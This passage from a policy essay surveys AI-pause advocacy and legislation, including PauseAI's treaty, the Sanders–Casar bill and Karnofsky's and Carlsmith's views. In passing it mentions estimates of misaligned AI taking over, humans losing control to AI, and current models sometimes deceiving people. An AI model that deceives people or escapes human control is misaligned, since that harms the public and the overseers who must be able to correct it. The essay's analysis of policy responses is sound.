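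The worry that work would move elsewhere has held up best. In July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%. He thought progress might even accelerate, because the company's staff and computing power would probably go to its competitors, giving the leading project more of both. The most cautious company would also lose its influence over policy.

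Alexander nevertheless wants a global pause. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to stop, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. Like Decker, he opposes SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026; cited earlier as thezvi), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with him about SURA but confirms that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. So not everyone who argues against "a pause" opposes a global one. Belrose opposed both unilateral and global pauses, but Alexander's objection no longer applies if everyone joins.

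Christiano is harder to classify. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. By the critics' argument, that estimate would lead him to demand a permanent halt. But he recommends transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and says that we should probably slow down now to prepare for slowing down more sharply later. He also warns that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. His recommendations are much milder than an indefinite global pause, although the sharper slowdown could turn out to be one.

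### An adjustable slowdown

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who recently left the UK AI Security Institute to speak freely, prefers an adjustable slowdown to a pause. Two consecutive parts of her October 2026 interview with Shapira are titled "Prevent Recursive Self-Improvement, Don't Ban It" and "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button".

A dial is attractive because it would let governments slow development slightly on weak evidence and more on strong evidence. They could also speed it up again in stages, which would reduce the jump that Belrose worried about. Governments with only a pause button must decide when the danger justifies stopping everything, and later when it is safe to start again. Both decisions would be fiercely political, and getting either one wrong could do great harm.

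A dial for the speed of AI development would be no easier to build than a pause button. Governments would need to measure progress inside AI companies, check on computers in other countries, and give somebody the authority to change the speed. Rodriguez's slowly rising ceiling on computing power would be a crude dial.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend that the US government prepare something similar without committing to use it. They favour steps now that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They stress that slowing AI could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour, and they think good preparation might even let AI advance faster than it does today while people keep the risks of automated research under control. Someone who hopes superintelligence is never built could support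 the same preparations in order to slow AI down.

Preferring a dial that slows AI development to a button that pauses it is weak evidence about what somebody will want later, because governments that can slow development a great deal may be able to stop it with the same tools. Hastings-Woodhouse can sensibly prefer a dial and still think that a pause would be better than nothing. In June 2026 she published a post about the "pause-shaped hole" in an Anthropic policy document, in which she asked whether the company was doing enough to call for a slowdown. The page for her interview includes an invitation to a London march held by PauseAI UK, which openly campaigns for a pause.

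### Judging a bill by its text

Even if everyone at ARI secretly wanted a global pause, a law requiring quarterly reports would only require companies to file those reports, and judges could not enforce its sponsors' unstated aims. To get a pause, the sponsors would need a new bill, majorities in both houses, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A global pause would also require an agreement with China.

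Rep. Casar has had to argue for the pause proposal already before Congress on its own merits. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he called for a pause on the most advanced systems at a Washington conference in September 2026, while stressing that he did not want to halt all AI development. He also rejected relying solely on auditors paid by the companies. A legislator can consistently vote for outside audits and against Casar's bill.

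House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued against a moratorium on grounds that have little force against a reporting rule. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* quotes him as saying "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". In the same interview, he said that companies could slow down if they wanted to and should meet with Congress to find the right balance. He was also worried about smothering innovation, so he may not support much regulation of any kind.

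Different members of the coalition would also want different things from the next bill. ARI wants to make it easier for companies to build data centres, while Sanders has proposed a moratorium on them. The two could both support incident reporting and still oppose each other on data centres. Critics who judge a bill's purpose by its most radical supporter have to explain why that supporter, rather than ARI or a cautious Republican, would control what came next.

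The text does not always favour the advocates, though. If Congress enacted ARI's blueprint as written, several powers in it could be used to make the rules stricter without another vote.

| Power in ARI's blueprint | How it could tighten | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards | The regulator can raise them in each cycle but can't reduce the margin of safety | Criteria in the law; technical rules can relax if the public stays equally safe |
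| List of dangers that companies must address | The regulator can add dangers but can't remove any | The law initially covers only a handful of developers |
| Emergency orders | Officials can halt development or recall a model | An order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, which must see substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| The whole system | Congress can renew it | It ends after nine years if Congress does nothing |

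The standards are designed only to become stricter, and a company could reasonably object to that even if it trusted everyone at ARI. The nine-year limit is a counterweight, because supporters would have to get the law renewed just to keep the existing standards. Officials would tighten standards under such a law using powers that Congress had already granted, so stricter standards would not be evidence that advocates had raised their demands. For a company that fears being stopped, the wording of the emergency power matters more than whether ARI's staff would privately welcome a pause.

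The text can't show how a law would change politics. A new regulator might reassure voters enough that they lose interest in a pause, or its reports might alarm them enough that they demand one. Needing a second majority is a real obstacle, but a smaller one if the first law helps create that majority.

### What would count as evidence about later demands

A group may leave a pause off its list of proposals because it opposes one, because it hasn't decided, or because it thinks asking would be useless. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *The Elite Eight*, a list of proposals it said it had chosen for being "both impactful and feasible given the stakeholder support". That standard ruled out proposals with too little support, even any that its staff wanted.

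Advocates may leave a pause off such lists today because of opposition in Congress rather than among voters. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. When the interviewer asked about support among his colleagues, he called it "incredible" but gave no numbers. Lobbyists need legislators' votes more than the public's approval, and Johnson's comments suggest why a group that needs Republican votes might avoid mentioning a pause. If that is the group's reason, it could start asking for one under a friendlier Congress.

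How much any statement should change a critic's mind depends on who would make it:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a group that will later want a pause makes the statement ÷ chance that a group that never will makes it).

Suppose the critic thinks a group is as likely as not to demand a pause later. Suppose also that 95% of the groups that will eventually demand one leave it out of their current platforms, as do all of the groups that never will. Seeing a platform without a pause should then lower the critic's estimate from 50% to only about 49%. Now suppose the group announces that it would oppose a global pause even if Congress were ready to pass one. If 5% of future pause supporters would say this, compared with 40% of the others, the estimate falls to 11%. The percentages are invented, but they show that silence is weak evidence because groups that will later demand a pause are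 nearly as likely to stay silent as groups that never will.

"We are not calling for a pause" is only slightly better evidence of future restraint than silence, because it describes an advocate's current position. "A pause is unrealistic" is a reason for restraint only until a pause becomes realistic, and Landau-Taylor suspected that most advocates' restraint was of this kind. An argument like Belrose's, that a pause would increase the danger, is stronger evidence because a change of government would not affect it, though new evidence could, as it has with parts of her own case.

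Actions that would obstruct a later pause are even more convincing. A group could oppose Casar's bill by name, even if it lost some allies, or agree that a federal law should override stricter state laws. ARI's support for more data centres is some evidence of this kind. But its blueprint would let states go beyond the federal rules, and it ends with a warning that ARI's position on any final bill will depend on the specific wording. Defenders of incremental laws recommend the same principle to critics, but it also means that ARI has made no promise about the next bill.

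Some critics would not be satisfied by any statement opposing a pause. Czerniawski acknowledged in The Blaze that Amodei says he opposes a blanket moratorium, but replied that Americans should question a deliberate slowdown, "whatever he chooses to call it". That reply is reasonable from someone who objects to the slowdown itself, but it gives no reason to think that Amodei would later demand a halt.

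A group could say that passing its bill would not lead it to ask for a pause, and name the discoveries or accidents that would. If the bill passed, none of those things happened, and the group demanded a pause anyway, critics would have good evidence that success had driven the escalation. It would be unreasonable to expect a group to oppose a pause whatever happened, because keeping that promise could mean ignoring a disaster.

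## Advocates who already ask for a global pause

Some advocates already ask publicly for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, so they have little room to escalate. The best-known groups are PauseAI, an international network of volunteers; PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore; ControlAI, which lobbies legislators in several countries; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Their plans differ in what they would stop and when they would allow it to resume.

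### What PauseAI would stop

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, that would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. The last test would cover companies that used better algorithms to stay under the computing limit. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

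An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve model releases, as well as training runs above a size much lower than the ban's threshold. PauseAI suggested a billion parameters. A model that small can run on a laptop, so licensing would cover many more models than the ban. To detect violations, governments could track chips, inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use and reward whistleblowers.

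GPT-4 was still close to the frontier when PauseAI chose it as a benchmark. Companies now sell many far more capable models and could not train replacements for them under the 2024 limit.

The proposal also explains how the rules might have to tighten. Training gets cheaper every year, and PauseAI expected that someone would eventually be able to build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggested limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, using the same means that governments use against illegal pornography, and limiting improvements in chips. This plan makes Barnett's fear that a long pause would need more and more control look reasonable. But the tightening would be a response to cheaper computing, whether or not advocates had won anything, and PauseAI published the idea in advance.

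In 2024 PauseAI wanted individual countries to pause immediately, and even suggested that California do so, though it didn't expect anyone to hold out alone for long. By mid-2026 it was asking for "a binding international treaty, never a unilateral pause", according to da Rui and Fournes's account of its strategy, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A treaty avoids much of the danger that Belrose saw in a partial pause, but is harder to get.

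Fournes, who runs PauseAI, and da Rui call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if they found it. They chose a single demand partly because people won't march for a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". PauseAI might therefore settle for something other than a pause, though its leaders would be hard to persuade that ordinary regulation was enough.

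PauseAI US also wants a treaty. In *Pause World*, Elmore is open to one overseen by the United Nations or one that starts with just the United States and China. She thinks a two-country treaty would be a strong base for expanding the pause, which she plainly intends to do.

### Treaty drafts, the Statement on Superintelligence and Krueger's moratorium

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, helped write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Countries would regulate systems that use computing power above a "Danger Threshold" and agree not to develop any above a higher "Moratorium Threshold". The draft would introduce regulation and prohibition together, whereas critics imagine prohibition coming later.

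ControlAI has since supported a push to ban superintelligence in Britain, and it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One British supporter warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". People can accept this argument about national sovereignty without having an opinion on the probability of extinction.

MIRI has drafted a full international agreement to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The drafters accept that inspections could expose secrets and that the agreement would cost industry and investors money, but they think a race would be worse. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher acknowledged that AI differs from the subjects of earlier treaties. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and the most useful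 systems are also the most dangerous. Most people already saw nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, which isn't yet true of AI. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, affected a market worth about $10 billion, and Nvidia alone is worth far more.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is much simpler. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Duchess of Sussex. Soon afterwards, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported 50,000 signatures. The statement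 contains no computing threshold or means of enforcement, which helps to explain how such different people could agree on it. A signatory might oppose PauseAI's treaty, because the statement would allow companies to keep improving AI short of superintelligence.

David Krueger went further in September 2026, telling The Indian Express that the world needs "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". Krueger is a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the founding chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI (biography in Krueger 2026, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*). In the interview, he was excited that the public and politicians had become more ready to act, but added that "regulation is not enough".

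Krueger's fear is much older than the movement's influence, although a critic could cite his example as proof that advocates ask for more as they gain influence. He recalled in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried about extinction when he learned about deep learning in 2012. He had hoped experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

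### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The bill's pause would bind only developers in the United States, but the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

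The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any they had not already released (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes these provisions). Taken literally, the ban on modifications could stop a company from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also uses the 10^25 threshold, but to determine who must report and submit to tests.

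After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need the department's approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to take a dangerous system off the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation.

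Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence in September. Their September 3 summary included systems that only match humans. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to systems that exceed humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The change may matter less than it seems, because the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify their own functions. Current models sometimes deceive people, so a strict regulator could apply the ban widely.

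Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

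Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original supporter of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day. Even with Democrats in control of both houses, the bill would face President Trump, whose Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing of new models, a much weaker measure.

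### When the pauses would end

None of these proposals sets a date for resuming development.

| Demand | When it would end | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | Developers know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control | The safety problem may have no solution, in which case PauseAI would never allow the training |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, and the public strongly supports it | A large minority of scientists, or a wary public, could remain unconvinced |
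| Krueger's moratorium | Not specified | Governments would have to agree on their own test |
| Pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | The new department has a full staff and has issued the required safety rules | Congress could withhold money, or a president could leave posts empty |
| Superintelligence ban in the same bill | Never | Only another act of Congress could lift it |

The pause in the bill is the only one that could end without any progress on making AI safe. A president who wanted faster development could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules, and companies could then resume work. PauseAI's version would be much harder to end and could easily become permanent, because someone would have to guarantee that a new system was safe.

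"Broad scientific consensus" could also take a very long time to reach. Estimates of the risk differ so much that some experts would probably need to change their minds before most people recognised a consensus. How long the ban lasted might depend on whether 70% agreement counted as consensus.

### How pause campaigners regard smaller laws

PauseAI is open about its aim, which is in its name. The groups in this wing of the movement also make public demands that moderates would find embarrassing, including limits on what computer scientists may publish. The charge of a hidden agenda could therefore fairly apply only to other groups, such as one that campaigns for incremental regulation but privately wants a global pause.

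However, a smaller law can work against people who oppose a pause even when its advocates are open about wanting one. Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", PauseAI suggested banning the training of AI on copyrighted material and making developers liable for crimes committed with their models. PauseAI valued the copyright ban partly because it would slow progress towards superintelligence. Many artists want the same ban so that companies can't use their work for free. A legislator who votes for the ban would help both groups, whatever the bill's sponsor intended.

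Something similar happened in Europe after PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes report that the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two lawmakers who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, to suggest extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to include conditional restrictions on development beyond certain levels of capability. This is fairly good evidence for the critics, because Benifei suggested building on an existing set of incremental rules. But it was only a suggestion, and the conference's organisers had an obvious reason to play up its importance.

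PauseAI's leaders also think that campaigning for a pause can help more modest laws pass. At the same conference, a member of the European Parliament told them that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. They want to build that support by organising voters, and expect those voters to help "any serious safety policy, not just a pause". ControlAI and MIRI would write the policies, while PauseAI would make it safer for politicians to vote for them. If this works, a disclosure law may pass because people marched for a pause, and its passage would be little evidence about whether disclosure laws lead to a pause.

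Brendan and Randan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI defend incremental laws as a way to build coalitions. When Sanders and Casar proposed a much stronger bill, Brendan Steinhauser said the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

His refusal could be sincere or tactical. The Steinhausers are trying to win over Republicans, and the bill came from two of the country's best-known progressives. When Shapira worried that AI safety was becoming a Democratic weapon against Trump, Brendan Steinhauser agreed that the movement had to avoid this and praised Senator Josh Hawley's work on AI, including a bill that addresses superintelligence. Steinhauser might support a ban sponsored by Hawley. He also hasn't waited for small laws to pass before asking for something bigger. On September 2, when Congress had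 done little to regulate AI, he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping to end the "reckless competition".

Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, doubts that incremental laws or protests against data centres will lead to strong action in time. Critics have nearly the opposite worry, that small laws may lead to a pause. If Shapira is right, conservatives who fear a pause have less reason to worry about a reporting rule.

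### The quarrel over people who work with the companies

Elmore directs her harshest criticism at people who share her fears but work at AI companies or, in her view, make excuses for those who do. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic". She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company. By that standard, Hubinger would not be serious about safety either, though he has publicly warned of extinction.

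Elmore also criticised Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the risk is far higher than her own 50–60%, and described what Mowshowitz does as "the definition of regulatory capture", though he favours much stronger rules than Congress is considering. The dispute is largely about who should control the development of AI. Elmore wants elected governments to do it, through democracy and diplomacy. She suspects that many safety researchers at the companies hope to bring about a new era themselves, which she compares to a coup against everyone on Earth. An Anthropic-sponsored law would probably not satisfy her even if it were strict, because the company would still be building the technology.

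Elmore finds it hard to understand why anyone who sees the danger would refuse to pause. "Why wouldn't you stop the train first?" she asked, adding that people might restart it later. Scott Alexander's answer is that a pause by a single company does little good if the others speed up. Elmore is asking for a treaty that would stop all of them, so the two disagree less than the tone of their quarrel suggests.

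Shapira says he and Elmore spent an earlier episode discussing how people who worry about AI behave like a "circular firing squad", unable to unite behind the same causes. A movement this divided is unlikely to be following a secret plan to move from transparency to prohibition. The infighting could still lead moderates to demand more to avoid being called sellouts, or it could drive them away. Da Rui and Fournes try to avoid infighting by treating the different kinds of advocate as allies with different jobs.

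### How large the pause campaigns are

PauseAI, excluding PauseAI US, has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year, according to da Rui and Fournes. ARI, which writes detailed federal legislation and lobbies Congress for it, almost certainly spends several times as much as PauseAI. PauseAI's leaders say that even the $3.5 million a year they would like for their most ambitious plan would be a "tiny fraction" of current spending on AI safety. Much of that spending, however, goes to technical research.

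PauseAI has used the money to build national groups in more than 15 countries and a community of thousands of supporters and volunteers. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month. Its French chapter, the first to support itself, has just over 100 paying members. In February 2026 about 300 people joined its march in London, up from a handful at its first protest in May 2023. PauseAI calls the march the largest AI safety protest to that date. The Statement on Superintelligence has 50,000 signatures, which suggests that far more people will endorse a ban than will campaign for one.

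People who join PauseAI often have concerns other than extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of its recruits are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI deliberately recruits such people. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with employment and moves on to catastrophic risk. Groups concerned with present-day harms helped organise the London march, and PauseAI's leaders say participants who came because of those harms supported a pause by the end of the day.

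If that happens often, the movement's centre could shift towards a pause even if no incremental group changes its position. High estimates of extinction risk would explain little of the shift, because many of the new supporters would have started out worrying about their jobs.

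## What advocates say they would choose if they could

PauseAI and its allies openly call for a pause. Critics are more suspicious of advocates who fear AI but ask for milder measures, because those advocates might secretly want a pause too. Several of them have said publicly whether they would choose one, and some of their answers support the critics' suspicion.

### Karnofsky's answers in 2023 and 2026

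In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked with the AI testing group METR to develop "responsible scaling policies", in which a company says which safeguards it needs before it can safely build or release a model with particular dangerous abilities. When people asked whether he also wanted a pause, Karnofsky said that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if companies developed advanced AI soon and on their current path.

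Karnofsky had in mind a drastic pause in which governments everywhere would stop work on making general AI more capable, including work on better algorithms, and stop companies from building more of the chips that matter most for large training runs. Most proposals at the time did not restrict chipmakers, as Belrose complained. The pause would end once researchers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would start again before anyone took a step they were less sure of. Karnofsky thought this cycle could reasonably go on for decades.

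He didn't campaign for this because he expected a campaign to produce something worse. Like Belrose, he feared that a pause with gaps would send researchers abroad or end in a sudden leap in capability. He also thought that loosely enforced rules might hold back only the companies that cared about safety. He thought an American moratorium on training anything bigger than the current models would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. But he thought a pause imposed by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it.

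Karnofsky preferred to build agreement on the conditions that would justify stopping. A LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes his hope for "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing" than he expected for an immediate pause. People who think dangerous AI is decades away can accept a rule that applies only to dangerous AI, since they don't expect it to affect them soon. He added that the most valuable step was agreeing to prepare for a pause, and that people could revise the conditions later.

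This is some of the critics' best evidence. An influential advocate wanted a global halt, promoted something milder because more people would accept it, and hoped to build on their agreement. But he explained this publicly, partly so that people wouldn't assume he opposed a halt just because he wasn't campaigning for one. His answer is also believable because he is married to Anthropic's president, and a global halt could have cost them a great deal of money.

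Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its scaling policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his account of the changes, he writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He doesn't think Anthropic should slow down while others carry on. Slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, but he finds that implausible. He still thinks that stopping alone to "sound the alarm" could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics.

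His 2023 answer was about a pause that everybody joined, so none of this contradicts it. But it shows how much his requests depend on what seems achievable. He writes that things might be different if there were "strong and broad political will" to treat AI like nuclear power. He had hoped that, if that will appeared, governments would treat the companies' voluntary policies as a minimum and demand more. If it didn't, the policies might be the best anyone could get. Since he asks for less when politicians lose interest, he will probably ask for more if they regain it, whatever the reason.

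### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whom Elmore called a sellout for joining Anthropic, would go much further than most incremental groups ask. Speaking only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026), he says it should be illegal for a company to take a potentially catastrophic step in AI development until a neutral third party has certified that the step meets clear safety standards. He also wants governments to be able to slow or stop AI internationally if the evidence shows they need to, which he calls "building the brakes". In his view, people who accept that slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive, but refuse to consider it, are planning to die if that turns out to be true.

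Carlsmith's test for when to keep waiting is similar to Bostrom's, but he gives much more weight to future generations. He counts both the 0.75% of people who die each year and an assumed 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should accept another year's delay if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts only people alive today, the threshold is about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a few years of safety research could easily pass this test, though maybe not decades of it. He criticises campaigners who would pause over a risk of 1% without asking how quickly research was reducing it, and those who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety.

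He also explains why the same person might reasonably favour racing at one time and pausing at another. Suppose your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if you build it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both of you go slowly. If the rival is going to rush anyway, you have good reason to rush too. If the rival is willing to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning is probably not worth that. So an advocate could oppose a pause because China wouldn't join, then demand one when China became willing, having changed their mind only about what China would do.

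Carlsmith has several worries about an international pause, and the hardest to fix is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. But inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a small team of researchers, and the surveillance needed to be sure that no such team existed would be "extremely scary in itself".

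Ending a pause safely is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next model without building any AI itself, just as aviation officials certify planes they don't make. An international regulator would need to see the leading country's secrets, and some of the regulator's staff might pass them to a rival. Countries could avoid this by pooling their work in a single project, or one country could impose its rules on the others. Carlsmith fears that either could concentrate power dangerously. He also worries that democracies could give up their lead to authoritarian states.

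He concludes that limits on computing power could probably hold off the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those would be the most useful years for safety research. He is sceptical of pauses lasting decades and thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, so he might support a global pause but wouldn't want it to become permanent. He also openly supports informing people about the danger and making use of shifts in what politicians consider acceptable when they happen, which would amount to a plan, announced in advance, to escalate in response to events.

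### Pausing now or later

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about timing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who brought them together in November 2026, writes in his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected (Patel 2026). Kokotajlo said that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil considers this much less likely. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems using a fixed stock of chips will improve themselves efficiently enough to make about ten years' progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

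Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, even though his estimate of a sudden acceleration would alarm most people. Someone can therefore think the danger is substantial without demanding an immediate halt. The episode's subtitle, a line from the conversation, suggests one reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". Both men think the situation is serious enough that society needs a real plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

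Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries could then negotiate a long slowdown, which the group thinks safety requires. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Its demands would therefore weaken if the first pause failed to produce a deal. This is hard to reconcile with critics' expectation that every demand will lead to a bigger one, although the group is starting from a very strong demand.

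Paul Christiano's position is close to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz summarises it as a pause on improvements to frontier algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). That could be the same plan as the milder-sounding slowdown in Christiano's lectures, but the pause sounds like PauseAI's position and the slowdown like Amodei's. Someone could therefore argue that Christiano has escalated, or that he hasn't, depending on which description they cite.

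Other people say they would pause at some point, but not yet. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post that disputes this position, lists four reasons they give:

- A later pause would give safety researchers more advanced AI to work with.
- The world will tolerate only so much pausing, so it should save the time for when it matters most.
- The public may turn against AI safety if a pause comes and no disaster seems near.
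- Today's models aren't dangerous yet.

These reasons would lead to different behaviour later. A person who gives the last one should want a pause as soon as models become dangerous. Someone who relies on the first could keep waiting and might never decide it was time to pause, because a better model will usually be coming soon.

### Disagreements among people who fear AI

Katja Grace argued for slowing AI well before most campaigners did. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), she recommended at least considering "not building the doom machine" as an alternative to building a safer one first.

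Grace's November 2026 list is more useful as evidence about her colleagues. She has the impression that people around her consider it sophisticated to worry a lot about over-regulation and about getting each rule exactly right. She replies that badly designed rules will often just slow AI by accident, which she would hardly mind. She also disagrees with her colleagues' fear of involving the public, whom some of them seem to regard as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake.

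Grace would have much less to argue about with her colleagues if they secretly wanted a halt as much as she does. Some may share her aim but distrust her methods, as Karnofsky did in 2023. Others probably think stopping would be a mistake. Grace was writing quickly about her own impressions, so her list can't show how many people belong in each group.

Concern about extinction doesn't always predict support for a pause. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue superintelligence. He told Shapira that he supports pausing AI, mostly because he fears what a handful of very powerful companies will do to everyone else (*This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, 2026). In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate existential risk but opposes a pause, arguing that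 much of AI's recent progress has come from growing investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. A pause might therefore mean never developing superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than the risk.

### The missing survey

Nobody seems to have published a good survey of what AI safety researchers or effective altruists think about a pause. Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed AI researchers in general about how likely various outcomes were. The Data for Progress poll that Casar cited was of the American public. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for the means to slow down, but it doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign think. Without a reliable figure for the share of advocates who privately want a halt, any claim that most of them do is a guess.

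Karnofsky's 2023 answers show why a survey would need more than one question. He said yes to a global pause in a world where everyone shared his views, probably yes to an American moratorium with public support, and no to a pause by executive order with patchy enforcement. A survey that asked only "Do you support a pause on AI?" could have counted him as a supporter or an opponent, depending on which pause he imagined. A good survey would describe each pause, including who had joined it and how it would end, and ask separately whether the respondent was campaigning for it. It would also need to report the answers of policy group staff separately from those of people who only read about AI safety, because it is the staff who lobby for bills.

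### Concealed and conditional preferences

Without a survey, the best evidence is what individuals have said. Their statements fall into three kinds.

| Position | Who has taken it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a pause now | Karnofsky in 2023, for the whole world | Knowing how to go further with negligible risk |
| | Lifland and the AI Futures Project | China refusing a deal and racing on |
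| | Christiano, in Mowshowitz's summary | Security and alignment good enough to continue |
| Would want one under some condition | Carlsmith | Evidence that safety requires it, and a workable way to do it |
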